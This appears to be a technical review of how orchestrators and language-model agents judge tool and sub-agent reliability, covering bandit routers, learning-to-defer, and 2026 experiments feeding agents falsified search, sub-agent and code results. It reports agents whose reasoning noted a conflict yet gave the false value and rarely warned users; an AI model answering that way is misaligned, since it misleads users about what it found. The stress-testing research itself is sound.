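Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs look suspicious and half of those are correct, while 95% of the other 800 are correct, so true reliability is 86%. The orchestrator checks every suspicious output and audits 5% of the rest. About 138 of the 240 outputs it grades are correct, a raw success rate of 57.5%. Weighting counts each correct suspicious output once and each correct audited output 20 times, which gives an estimate of (100 + 38 × 20)/1,000, or 86%.

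Large weights make the estimate noisy. Here its standard error is 12 points, mostly because the number of audits varies by chance. Dividing by the sum of the weights 1/π_i on the checked calls, instead of by n, removes most of this effect and reduces the standard error to about 2.9 points.

The method works only if every call has some chance of being checked, because weighting cannot make up for calls that the orchestrator never checks. The probability of each check, π_i, must also be known. It is unknown when a language model chooses which outputs to check, so it is better to have a program draw a random number to decide and record π_i with the grade.

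### Bandits

Choosing which component to call is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays, and has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some features of the situation before choosing, as an orchestrator sees the request.

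LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues introduced in 2010 for recommending news articles, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. If x is the list of numbers that describes a request, component j scores

x · θ_j + α √(xᵀ A_j⁻¹ x),

and the orchestrator calls the component with the highest score. The first term is the estimated reliability and the second is the bonus, with α setting its size. The estimate comes from two running totals over the past calls to j:

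A_j = εI + Σ x xᵀ,  b_j = Σ y x,  θ_j = A_j⁻¹ b_j,

where ε is a small number that makes it possible to invert A_j before there are any grades.

In the simplest case, x is (1, 0) for a simple request and (0, 1) for an ambiguous one, and the estimates are ordinary success rates for each kind of request. After 90 simple calls and 10 ambiguous ones, the bonus is about α/√90 for simple requests and α/√10 for ambiguous ones. The larger bonus makes the orchestrator more likely to try the tool on ambiguous requests, where it has fewer observations. When x comes from a text encoder, grades on one request also reduce the uncertainty about similar ones.

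Suppose all requests are of one kind and α is 0.5. Sub-agent A has been right on 85 of 100 calls, so its score is 0.85 plus a bonus of 0.05, or 0.90. B has been right on three of four, so its score is 0.75 plus a bonus of 0.25, or 1.00, and the orchestrator tries B. If both keep these success rates, B's score falls below A's after eight more calls. B gets at most about 25 calls in all, because its score has then fallen to 0.85 and A's always stays above that.

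LinUCB therefore stops exploring, and it would miss a later update that raised B to 95%. Discounting prevents this by multiplying every A_j and b_j by a factor γ at each request. Both totals shrink in the same proportion, so the estimates stay the same while the bonuses of unused components grow. With γ at 0.997, A's record levels off at the equivalent of about 320 calls, and B gets about one request in 22, which in effect checks whether B has improved. While B remains at 75%, these checks lower average accuracy by about half a percentage point.

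### ParetoBandit

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, built a router for language models that combines discounted LinUCB with a limit on average spending. It handles each request as follows:

1. A small text encoder turns the request into 25 numbers, and the router adds a constant.
2. For each model, the router calculates the LinUCB estimate and bonus, with α at 0.01. It widens the uncertainty of neglected models by dividing xᵀA⁻¹x by 0.997^d, where d is the number of requests since the model's last use or grade.
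3. It subtracts a price penalty, (0.3 + λ) · c, where c is the model's price on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1 and λ is a surcharge that starts at zero. It then picks the model with the highest score.
4. When the grade arrives, the router multiplies that model's A and b by 0.997 for every request since their last update and adds the new result.
5. It updates a moving average m of spending per request and changes the surcharge by 0.05 · (m/B − 1), where B is the spending limit. The surcharge stays between 0 and 5.

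The widening in step 2 is capped at 200-fold, so a model's bonus can grow at most 14-fold, a limit it reaches after about 1,760 requests without use. Without the cap, an unused model's bonus would eventually exceed any price penalty.

In the tests, the router chose between Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their average quality scores were 0.793, 0.923 and 0.932, and Gemini cost about 530 times as much per request as Llama. After the basic price penalty, the averages are 0.793, 0.823 and 0.757, so Mistral scores highest. If spending runs 20% over the limit for ten requests, the surcharge reaches 0.1, and Llama scores slightly higher than the other two.

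A second rule excludes any model priced above the highest price divided by 1 + λ, so any surcharge above zero excludes the most expensive model. The router then gets no new grades for that model until the surcharge returns to zero, so the spending limit itself creates selective feedback.

#### Changes in price and quality

Taberner-Miller tested the router on 1,824 prompts from nine benchmarks, in three phases of 608, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had already scored the quality of every model's answer to every prompt, based on reasoning, following instructions and clarity. For each prompt, the router was given only the score of the model it picked.

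In the first test, Gemini became almost free in the second phase and returned to its normal price in the third. The table shows spending as a multiple of the tightest of three limits.

| Router | Normal price | Gemini almost free | Normal price again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, no spending limit | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Discounting, no spending limit | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 |
| ParetoBandit | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

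ParetoBandit used Gemini more while it was cheap, which raised the average quality score by 0.071, and its spending then returned to the limit. Discounting without a spending limit was expensive because it keeps raising the bonuses of rarely used models, including high-priced ones. The router without discounting stayed close to this limit partly by luck, since it spent about three times too much at the loosest limit.

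In the second test, Mistral's quality score fell to 0.75 for the middle phase while its price stayed the same. At the middle spending limit, ParetoBandit cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%. This was only a partial response, since Mistral was now worse than Llama on average as well as more expensive, but because of it the router continued to receive grades for Mistral. After Mistral's quality recovered, its share rose only to 54%, and the average score was 0.863, compared with 0.885 before the decline.

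Larger declines took longer to undo. Taberner-Miller counts a return to 97% of the earlier score as full recovery. The score recovered fully within 608 requests after declines of up to about 17%, and within 1,216 after declines of up to about 30%. After the most severe declines, the score over the next 608 requests was only about 90% of its earlier level. Using Llama for every request would have given about the same score, which suggests that the router had hardly begun to use Mistral again. Taberner-Miller notes that the price penalty can outweigh the exploration bonus, so recovery depends mainly on the old grades fading.

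The bonus is also too small to guarantee that a new model gets a trial. When Taberner-Miller added Gemini 2.5 Flash, the router had to send it 20 requests regardless of its score. In a test where the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, though its eventual share was only 4% to 10%. In another test, the router rejected a cheap but bad new model every time.

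Starting estimates from old records helped, even when they came from a single benchmark. Compared with always picking the best model for each prompt, a router with no starting estimates lost 78 quality points in total over the 1,824 prompts. Good starting estimates with the weight of 1,000 observations reduced this loss to 56. Swapping the scores of the best and worst models in the old records raised it to 107, but with a weight of 10, the swapped records did no measurable harm.

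These results come from a favourable setting, because every request received a score immediately and the judge never changed. Which model counts as best for a given prompt also depends on the judge. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with DeepSeek-R1 about the best model on only about half of 2,000 sampled prompts, although all three judges ranked the models in the same order on average.

Sparse grading would be a larger problem. The router discounts old grades with each new request, graded or not, and with a factor of 0.997 its memory has a total weight of about 333 requests. If a team graded only 5% of requests, the memory would hold about 17 grades for estimating 26 coefficients for each of three models. Keeping 333 grades in memory would require a factor of about 0.99985, and the router would then adapt about 20 times more slowly. Taberner-Miller lists tuning the factor for partial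 and delayed grades as future work.

### Learning an expert's usual pattern

The deferral system that Mou and colleagues tested on image labelling learns in advance how an expert's reliability tends to change. Its recurrent network carries a summary of past cases from one case to the next. To decide whether to defer, the system also takes as input the new case and whether the expert's last known answer was right. It gets the expert's result on every case during training, but in use it gets results only for the cases it defers, and otherwise keeps the last known result.

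The table compares this network with a fixed deferral rule and with a simpler system that learns a separate rule for each position in the sequence and is never given outcomes. The X-ray figures are AUROCs for detecting medical findings, and the other figures are accuracies.

| Task and simulated expert | Fixed rule | Recurrent network | Separate rule per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: accuracy collapses late | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
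| Images: temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Images: gradual rise and decline | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Chest X-rays: general radiology | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Chest X-rays: emergency department | 0.774 | 0.806 | 0.807 |
| Hate speech: steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% | 91.6% |
| Hate speech: warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% | 92.4% |
| Hate speech: improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% | 93.4% |

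The experts are all simulated people whose chance of being right depends only on how far they are into the sequence. The X-ray experts follow the timing of fatigue observed in a study of radiology residents, but Mou and colleagues made the swings in accuracy larger than those of real radiologists. They invented the accuracy curves for the hate-speech experts. The image experts are based on three real people. When Mou and colleagues replayed the 200 real answers from each of them, the gains over the fixed rule were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last is too small to distinguish from chance.

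The simpler system did about as well on most tasks, although it never receives outcomes. Late or missing outcomes lowered the recurrent network's performance only slightly on the image task. For the annotator whose accuracy collapsed, immediate outcomes added 0.36 points, with a standard error of 0.21. They added 0.15 points if they arrived only every ten steps, 0.27 if 30% of them were wrong, and 0.25 if the system received only a quarter of them. A late outcome does more harm than an occasional wrong one because it describes the expert's earlier state. For the other two annotators, outcomes added less than 0.05 points in every condition.

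A learned schedule can also mislead a recurrent network. Mou and colleagues extended the image sequences ten steps beyond the training length. When the third annotator's accuracy was 10 points lower in those steps, the network did 1.6 points worse than the fixed rule.

### Guarantees on regret

Theorists measure how well a learner does by its regret, which is its total loss over T calls minus that of a benchmark with more information. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss per call approaches the benchmark's. Two recent papers prove such guarantees for delegation, but under assumptions that exclude many cases an orchestrator would face.

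Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study a learner that can answer each case itself or hand it to one of the experts available at that moment. It observes only whether the option it chose was right. On call t, it chooses at random among all its options with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half, and otherwise takes the option with the highest score. It then weights the outcome by the inverse of the probability of choosing that option, as with audits at known rates.

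Expected regret against the best fixed linear rule is at most proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the number of calls. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million calls, or 1% of a full error per call. The proof assumes that a single linear rule minimises the training loss on every call. It allows experts to change over time only because the description of each case can include the time and other current conditions. A single linear rule is unlikely to be the best choice both before and after an update that the description doesn't reveal.

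The falling rate of exploration also makes unexpected changes slow to detect. After a million calls, with four possible answers and three experts, each option gets a random trial on one call in 700. Collecting 46 grades for a neglected expert would then take about 32,000 calls. Discounted LinUCB doesn't have this problem because its bonuses for unused components keep growing.

Dang and colleagues also prove a better rate, proportional to √T, which would be 0.1% per call over a million calls. It requires one option to stand out on every call. Each possible answer is scored by its probability of being right, and each expert by one minus its expected cost. The best option's score must be at least 1 − 1/√T of the total, which is 99% for 10,000 calls. But the answers' scores always add up to 1 and an expert's score can't exceed 1, so no expert can have more than half of the total. The better rate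 therefore applies only when one of the learner's own answers is almost certainly right and the experts are almost worthless, which leaves almost no reason to defer.

The main experiment used 100,000 news articles on four topics and three simulated experts, who each started with knowledge of two topics. The experts' knowledge and availability both changed over time. The learner mostly sent cases to experts who could answer them, and its overall accuracy rose. But the learner used a different step size and exploration schedule from those in the proofs, so the experiment doesn't test the guarantee directly.

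*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Antony Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called BOT-Orch. It scores each agent by taking the agent's average reward and subtracting a penalty for how far its usual outputs are from what the task calls for. The penalty is a Wasserstein distance, the least amount of work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another. BOT-Orch then chooses an agent at random, with higher-scoring agents more likely to be chosen.

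The paper states a regret bound proportional to √T for bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks as 1/√t. The theorem doesn't cover the selective feedback in the experiments, where only the chosen agent's reward is observed, because its update uses the reward of every agent on every call.

The bound also can't hold as stated when different agents suit different tasks. It compares the orchestrator with the best agent for each task, but the weights in the update don't depend on the task. Suppose one agent is right only on questions about prices, a second is right only on all other questions, and the two kinds of question arrive at random in equal numbers. Whatever the weights, the orchestrator is right half the time, while choosing the best agent for each task would always give the right answer, so regret is T/2. The usual guarantee for this type of update compares the orchestrator with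 the best single agent.

In the most realistic experiment, BOT-Orch assigned each of 114 breast tumour cases to either a classifier or a simulated human. Halfway through, Antony Oliver and colleagues altered the measurements in a way that favoured the human. BOT-Orch was right on 99.3% of cases with its penalty and 90.5% without it. Choosing at random also scored 90.5%, and a standard bandit method scored 91.9%. BOT-Orch calculates the penalty for both agents before each choice, so it uses information that the other methods lack. A similar gain is likely only if an orchestrator has an equally good description of what a correct result should look like.

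## How language-model agents judge their tools and sub-agents

Many orchestrators rely on the language model to judge whether to trust each result, without keeping counts or using trained reliability models. Several experiments from 2026 test that judgement, mostly by giving agents results that the researchers had falsified.

### False results from three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 language models on three jobs:

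- **Web search.** The model answered factual questions, and the researchers edited the search results to support a plausible wrong answer. For a question about Germany's chancellor, the results named a former one, Olaf Scholz.
- **Sub-agent.** The model asked a sub-agent to summarise documents, and the researchers made one main claim in each summary false. One summary described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
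- **Code executor.** The model solved arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed its sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent put the false content into its final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only items the model got right in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

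| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41.1% of the false search results, while GPT-5.4 nano adopted 83.4%. With the code executor, the rates ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. The researchers also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Their adoption rates were between 49% and 59%, and their override rates were between 33% and 40%.

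### Why adoption alone does not prove overreliance

Agents use tools to get information they lack. If a search engine is right 95% of the time and the agent knows nothing about the subject, the best policy is to believe every result. The agent would then believe all of the false results and still be right 95% of the time.

Some of the adoption of false results that Yang and colleagues measured was sensible, because the agents had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Agents adopted 76.6% of false results about facts that change quickly, compared with 59.7% for facts that never change. They adopted 55.4% of false claims about papers published after their training data ended, compared with 24.0% for older papers. In another test, agents answered four-option questions about long documents using only a sub-agent's report. They adopted 94.7% of the false claims, but believing the report was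 sensible because they answered 99.2% of the questions correctly with an honest report and only 40.3% without one.

The override rate is better evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose an agent is right on 85% of arithmetic problems by itself, the code executor is right on 99%, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the executor is

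0.15 × 0.99 / (0.15 × 0.99 + 0.85 × 0.01) = 95%.

The agent should therefore defer, although this will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The agents in the experiment had no record showing that their executor was faulty, and few agents would expect a code executor to get every number wrong.

The clearest signs of overreliance are errors that an agent could reject without knowing anything about the tool's record. Agents gave the false number as their answer in 14.7% of runs when its sign was reversed, compared with 56.3% when the sign was right. In a separate search test, the researchers inserted answers to unrelated questions into the results, such as "11" for Germany's chancellor, and agents adopted 12.6% of them. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after a search. An agent could also have detected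 the faulty executor by asking it to print the number 1, because the researchers altered every number in the output by the same factor.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

Agents often made extra calls after receiving false results, especially to the code executor, which suggests that something looked wrong to them. The written reasoning of two Qwen models is more direct evidence. In the code runs where they adopted the false number, the models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. The conflict figures somewhat overstate how often the models noticed the false number, because Yang and colleagues also counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts.

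Across the search and code tests, the agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content. Muse Glimmer 30B wrote most of those warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%.

Linear probes could also separate true results from false ones using the models' activations. Trained on activations recorded just after the code executor's first result, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 in all three open models that the researchers examined. Reversed signs probably made the false results easier to detect. The researchers then pushed the activations toward the "false result" side while the model wrote its answer. A mild push made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false results and answer more accurately. In the other two models, adopting fewer false results did not bring similar gains in accuracy. The strongest push made all three models less accurate even when the results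 were true.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, likewise found that doubtful language was a poor sign of caution. Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it used more hedging words after its first search. The researchers also trained a logistic regression to predict whether an agent would eventually fail, using features of the first tool call such as how many words the question shared with the returned page. Its AUROC was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B. When only the first result was false, its AUROC for Qwen fell to 0.52 because the agent often recovered.

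### Prompts, labels and training

#### Instructions to be careful

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The "compare" instruction was to weigh each result against what the model already knew, "verify" was to make more tool calls to investigate conflicts, and "disclose" was to report conflicts to the user. The table shows how often the models adopted false content and how accurate they were when the results were true.

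| Instruction | Search: adopted | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: adopted | Sub-agent: accuracy | Code: adopted | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

The "compare" instruction reduced adoption of false results most for search and the sub-agent, but it also led models to reject true results. On the search questions that allowed a like-for-like comparison, it lowered adoption of false results by 5.3 points and accuracy with true results by 3.3 points. Even if every avoided adoption became a right answer, the instruction would help only when more than 38% of search results were false (3.3/(3.3 + 5.3)). Agents also often overrate their own work, so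 their view of their own answers is an unreliable standard for comparison.

"Verify" barely reduced accuracy, so it is the safer default, although its benefit was uneven. With the sub-agent, nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer 30B, whose adoption fell by 18.5 and 14.9 points. The other four models changed by −1.3 to +6.8 points. The experiment also gave verification little chance to work, because a second request to the sub-agent returned the same text, the executor repeated the same distortion, and the researchers edited new search results to support the same wrong answer. Checking against a second source with independent errors would be a fairer test.

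#### Reliability labels

A tool's provider, or an orchestrating program with its own estimates, could attach a reliability label to each result. Yang and colleagues attached labels to false search results and told the six models to take them into account. Compared with no label, a "Low" label reduced adoption of the false results by 4.0 percentage points, and a "High" label made no clear difference. A numerical rating of 0.10 reduced adoption by 2.5 points, to 71.5%. The models could answer about half of the questions without searching, so a model that took the 0.10 rating literally would often have preferred its own answer.

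Telling a model how reliable a result is therefore does little to control how the model uses it. Instead, an orchestrating program can apply the reliability estimate before the model reads the result, as in the Bayesian design of Papamarkou and colleagues.

#### Training

Training changed the agents' behaviour only slightly, or for the worse. Yang and colleagues tried four methods on Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B:

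- Fine-tuning on successful runs with true results lowered accuracy in all three models, and raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption of false results by 12 points.
- Adding successful runs in which the agent had resisted a false result still raised adoption for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma, by 10 and 4 points.
- Direct preference optimisation showed the model pairs of responses to the same false result and favoured the one that resisted it. This lowered adoption in all three models, by at most 4.7 points. Only that largest reduction, for Qwen, was clearly more than chance.
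- Reinforcement learning rewarded right answers whether the results were true or false. It lowered Qwen's adoption by 2.5 points and slightly raised the other two models', with all three changes within the margin of error.

The training used artificial search results and fairly small models, so larger efforts might do better.

### Copying a classifier's answers

Agents may treat a trained classifier differently from a search engine, because a classifier can give a confidence figure with its answer. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) had agents assign each paper in a citation network to one of 40 subjects. The agents could request a label and a confidence figure from a graph neural network, a model that classifies an item partly by its links to other items. A separate call returned a score that indicated when the classifier was likely to be wrong.

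An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the classifier on about 98% of papers. In 83% of cases it made only one call, which gave it the label and the confidence figure but not the warning score. Smaller versions of the model agreed with the classifier less often, 97% of the time with 3 billion parameters and 60% with 1.5 billion. The version with half a billion parameters could hardly use the tool.

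Copying was usually better than the agent's own judgement. The table shows each approach's accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter model, grouped by how many of a paper's neighbours in the network shared its subject. One alternative agent could look up the known subjects of neighbouring papers. The last column counts a paper as correct if any of the three agents got it right.

| Neighbours with the same subject | Classifier | Agent with classifier | Agent with no tool | Agent with neighbours' subjects | Any agent right |
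|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 16% | 13% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% | 93% |

Wang and Vemuri describe the gap of 12 to 22 points between the agent with the classifier and the last column as the cost of deference, but the agent couldn't have avoided much of it. It had no access to the neighbour lookup, so it couldn't have switched to the lookup in the third group. The last column also relies on hindsight, like the perfect router in the earlier experiments.

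They then measured how much of the gap a selection rule could recover. The rule used four standard signals: the classifier's confidence, the number of neighbours, how much the neighbours agreed on a subject, and how much they disagreed with the classifier. Across the three groups, the agent with the classifier was right on 48.1% of papers, and at least one of the agents was right on 65.6%. The best rules were right on 50.8% to 53.7%, recovering one sixth to one third of the gap. On a second network, of Wikipedia articles, the best rules recovered only 12% to 14% of the gap. Other signals might do better, but a perfectly sceptical agent using only these four would still have made most of the same mistakes.

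Qwen may be unusual in copying the classifier almost every time. Agents built on Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B agreed with the classifier on only 53% and 60% of papers. Disagreeing with it made them less accurate, at 32% and 36% compared with the classifier's 49%. The prompt also told all the agents to gather evidence from tools before answering, which may have encouraged them to defer to the classifier.

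### When a bad tool is worse than none

If an agent could recognise and ignore bad results, a faulty tool would do no more harm than an absent one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying only whether the tool returned true results, nothing useful, or false results, while keeping the agent's prompt, available actions and step limit the same. Their tasks included HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true. HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and scores on the other tasks are the percentage correct.

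| Task and model | True results | No results | False results | Break-even share of true results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| Maths problems with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

False results were worse than none in every case. The last column follows from the other three. If a share s of tasks gets only true results and the rest get only false ones, the tool helps when

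s > (none − false) / (true − false).

On HotpotQA, a search tool helps Qwen2.5-7B only if it works on more than 44% of tasks, and helps GPT-4o only if it works on more than 79%. GPT-4o can already answer many of the questions without searching, so a good tool helps it less and a bad one hurts it more. A team that gives its agent a stronger model should therefore check whether the old tools are still worth calling.

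Believing false results probably explains only part of the loss. When the tool returned false results, GPT-4o used 7.8 of its 8 allowed steps on average, so it often seems to have kept searching instead of answering from memory. Making the agent answer without the tool after a few unhelpful results might recover some of the loss.

The harm depended on whether the errors continued. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA when only the first search returned false results, well above its score without any search results. It scored 9.5 when every search returned a related but wrong page.

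Simple remedies did little. A warning that tool results might be unreliable brought modest gains. Repeating each query and accepting the result only if the answers were consistent helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat but made Llama 3.1 8B worse. When most results were false, this check rejected nearly all the false ones Qwen received, but Qwen then had to answer from its own knowledge, which was often inadequate. Detecting bad results is therefore most useful when an agent has another source of information.

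### Learning from a track record

The agents in these experiments knew nothing about a tool's past performance. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied agents that could gain such knowledge over a series of games. Four agents had to submit a four-part password, and each knew the answer to only one part. For the other parts, an agent could see who had endorsed an answer but not what the answer was.

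In each round, an agent could pass, pay a coin to solve another agent's puzzle itself, or submit a password. A wrong password eliminated the agent that submitted it. If no agent submitted a password, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen controlled when it was wrong.

Chen measured trust by how often the agents paid to check. The table shows the average number of checks per game in three conditions. In the first, the agents had no memory of earlier games. In the other two, they kept a running summary. In one of these the scripted partner was always right, and in the other it was wrong only in the first game.

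| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut them less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that reduction is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how often it checked, and its teams scored worst because they kept checking and often failed to submit a password.

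These counts include checks of every teammate, so they imperfectly measure trust in the scripted partner. Without memory, GPT-5.1 directed only 7% of its checks at the scripted partner, so most of the drop in its checks came from checking copies of itself less. Claude Opus 4.6 provides better evidence because its checks of the scripted partner fell from about 1.2 to 0.2 per game.

The models also responded differently when a partner made one early error. GPT-5.1 then aimed 48% of its checks at that partner, up from 7% with no memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks across the whole team.

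#### Clustered and spread failures

Chen then compared partners that failed twice in 11 games. When the failures came in games 1 and 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its later checks at that partner, and Opus 4.6 directed 53%. When they came in games 1 and 5, the shares were 24% for Sonnet and 37% for Opus. The total number of checks was almost the same either way, so clustering the failures mainly affected whom the models checked.

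A discounted count would have done the opposite, giving more weight to failures in games 1 and 5 than to failures in games 1 and 2, because game 5 is more recent than game 2. With γ at 0.9, failures in games 1 and 5 would together count as 0.88 of a fresh failure after the last game, and failures in games 1 and 2 as 0.74. Chen suggests that the models' summaries turn two adjacent failures into a story about an unreliable partner. Two failures in a row may also have been easier to notice, since the agents never saw the wrong answers and had to infer them from conflicts and failed passwords.

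Clustering didn't always have this effect. When the two failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at the partner, less than when the failures were spread out. That average includes the three games before the first failure, but Opus was also less suspicious by the end of the series than it was after two failures at the start. Each condition had only five to ten runs, so the differences between schedules are uncertain.

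#### Finding the most reliable peer

In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model first saw how its peers had answered several earlier questions, usually five. It then saw their answers to a new question and gave its own. In the sample the paper prints, the earlier answers aren't marked right or wrong, so the model has to work out which were right.

Judging a peer by its answers to earlier questions can be easier than answering the new question. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of five earlier questions, each with ten options. It will agree with a peer that is always right on about three of them. If the model's mistakes are random, it will agree with a peer that is always wrong on only about 0.2 of them on average. The difference would be smaller if the model and the peer tended to make the same mistakes.

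Small models mostly ignored their peers' track records. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models to give correct final answers, then tested them with the peers' roles reversed, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record would have done much worse. When Qwen 2.5 3B could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths questions and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding questions. It relied mainly on the current answers and little on who had given them.

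The researchers therefore split the task in two:

1. The model sees only the record and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is.
2. The model sees that summary, the new question and the peers' current answers, but no longer the record itself.

Splitting the task so that the model first names the most reliable peer raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on coding questions from 50.0% to 75.7%, even without training, when it saw the peers' answers without their reasoning. Rewarding the model during training for naming the right peer in that first step raised accuracy to 89.2%. Giving the same reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

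Larger models named the most reliable peer more than 85% of the time without special training. Identifying that peer helped most when three of the four peers gave deliberately wrong but well-argued answers. On 90 general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.8% with the two-step method when it saw only the peers' answers, and 84.4% when it had no record. GPT-5.2 improved from 85.6% to 88.9%. When all the peers tried to answer correctly, the strongest models gained little or nothing. A second test had only 40 questions, so each question is worth 2.5 percentage points. The main results don't show whether large models need the separate step or would have used the record anyway.

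An agent that relies on a record is also vulnerable when a peer changes. When the peers' roles were reversed, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy under the two-step method fell by more than 40%. The record covered only a few questions and contained no sign of the change. An agent that uses records this way therefore needs forgetting and change detection, just as a numerical estimate does.

### What the agents could see

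Differences in what the agents could see may explain why these findings seem to conflict. In the tests with falsified results, the agents saw only what a tool returned, not its past record, and they often believed it. In Chen's game, they could see their partners' history but not their answers, and the more capable models used the history. Zhou and colleagues provided both, and small models followed the current answers until the researchers made them study the record separately. The weak effect of reliability labels fits the same pattern, since the models read those labels next to a convincing result. This comparison doesn't prove the explanation, because it spans different models and tasks. A direct test would vary the record and the content in a single experiment.

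Orchestrators may also judge a sub-agent by its name. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that displayed model names and families affected which sub-agents an orchestrator consulted and whose answer it used, even after another sub-agent had contradicted that answer. The orchestrators had no record of the sub-agents' earlier work, so the study doesn't show that they prefer a name to a record. A name can be reasonable evidence when no record exists, much as partial pooling uses data from similar components. But names can be wrong, and of the three remedies the study tested, hiding the names helped most consistently.

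All of these settings are artificial, and this affects the results. Researchers who made tools return false results usually did so for a whole task, while real tools tend to be wrong occasionally and on particular kinds of request. Chen hid the answers, so agents had little to judge by except the record. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with deceptive peers, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong.

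Real components are much harder to tell apart. A sub-agent that is right 95% of the time will answer five questions in a row correctly 77% of the time, and one that is right 85% of the time will do so 44% of the time. A language model can't reliably distinguish the two by reading five past answers, however well it reasons. Distinguishing them can take hundreds of calls, and a program that counts the grades in such a long record uses less compute than a language model and is less likely to miscount.
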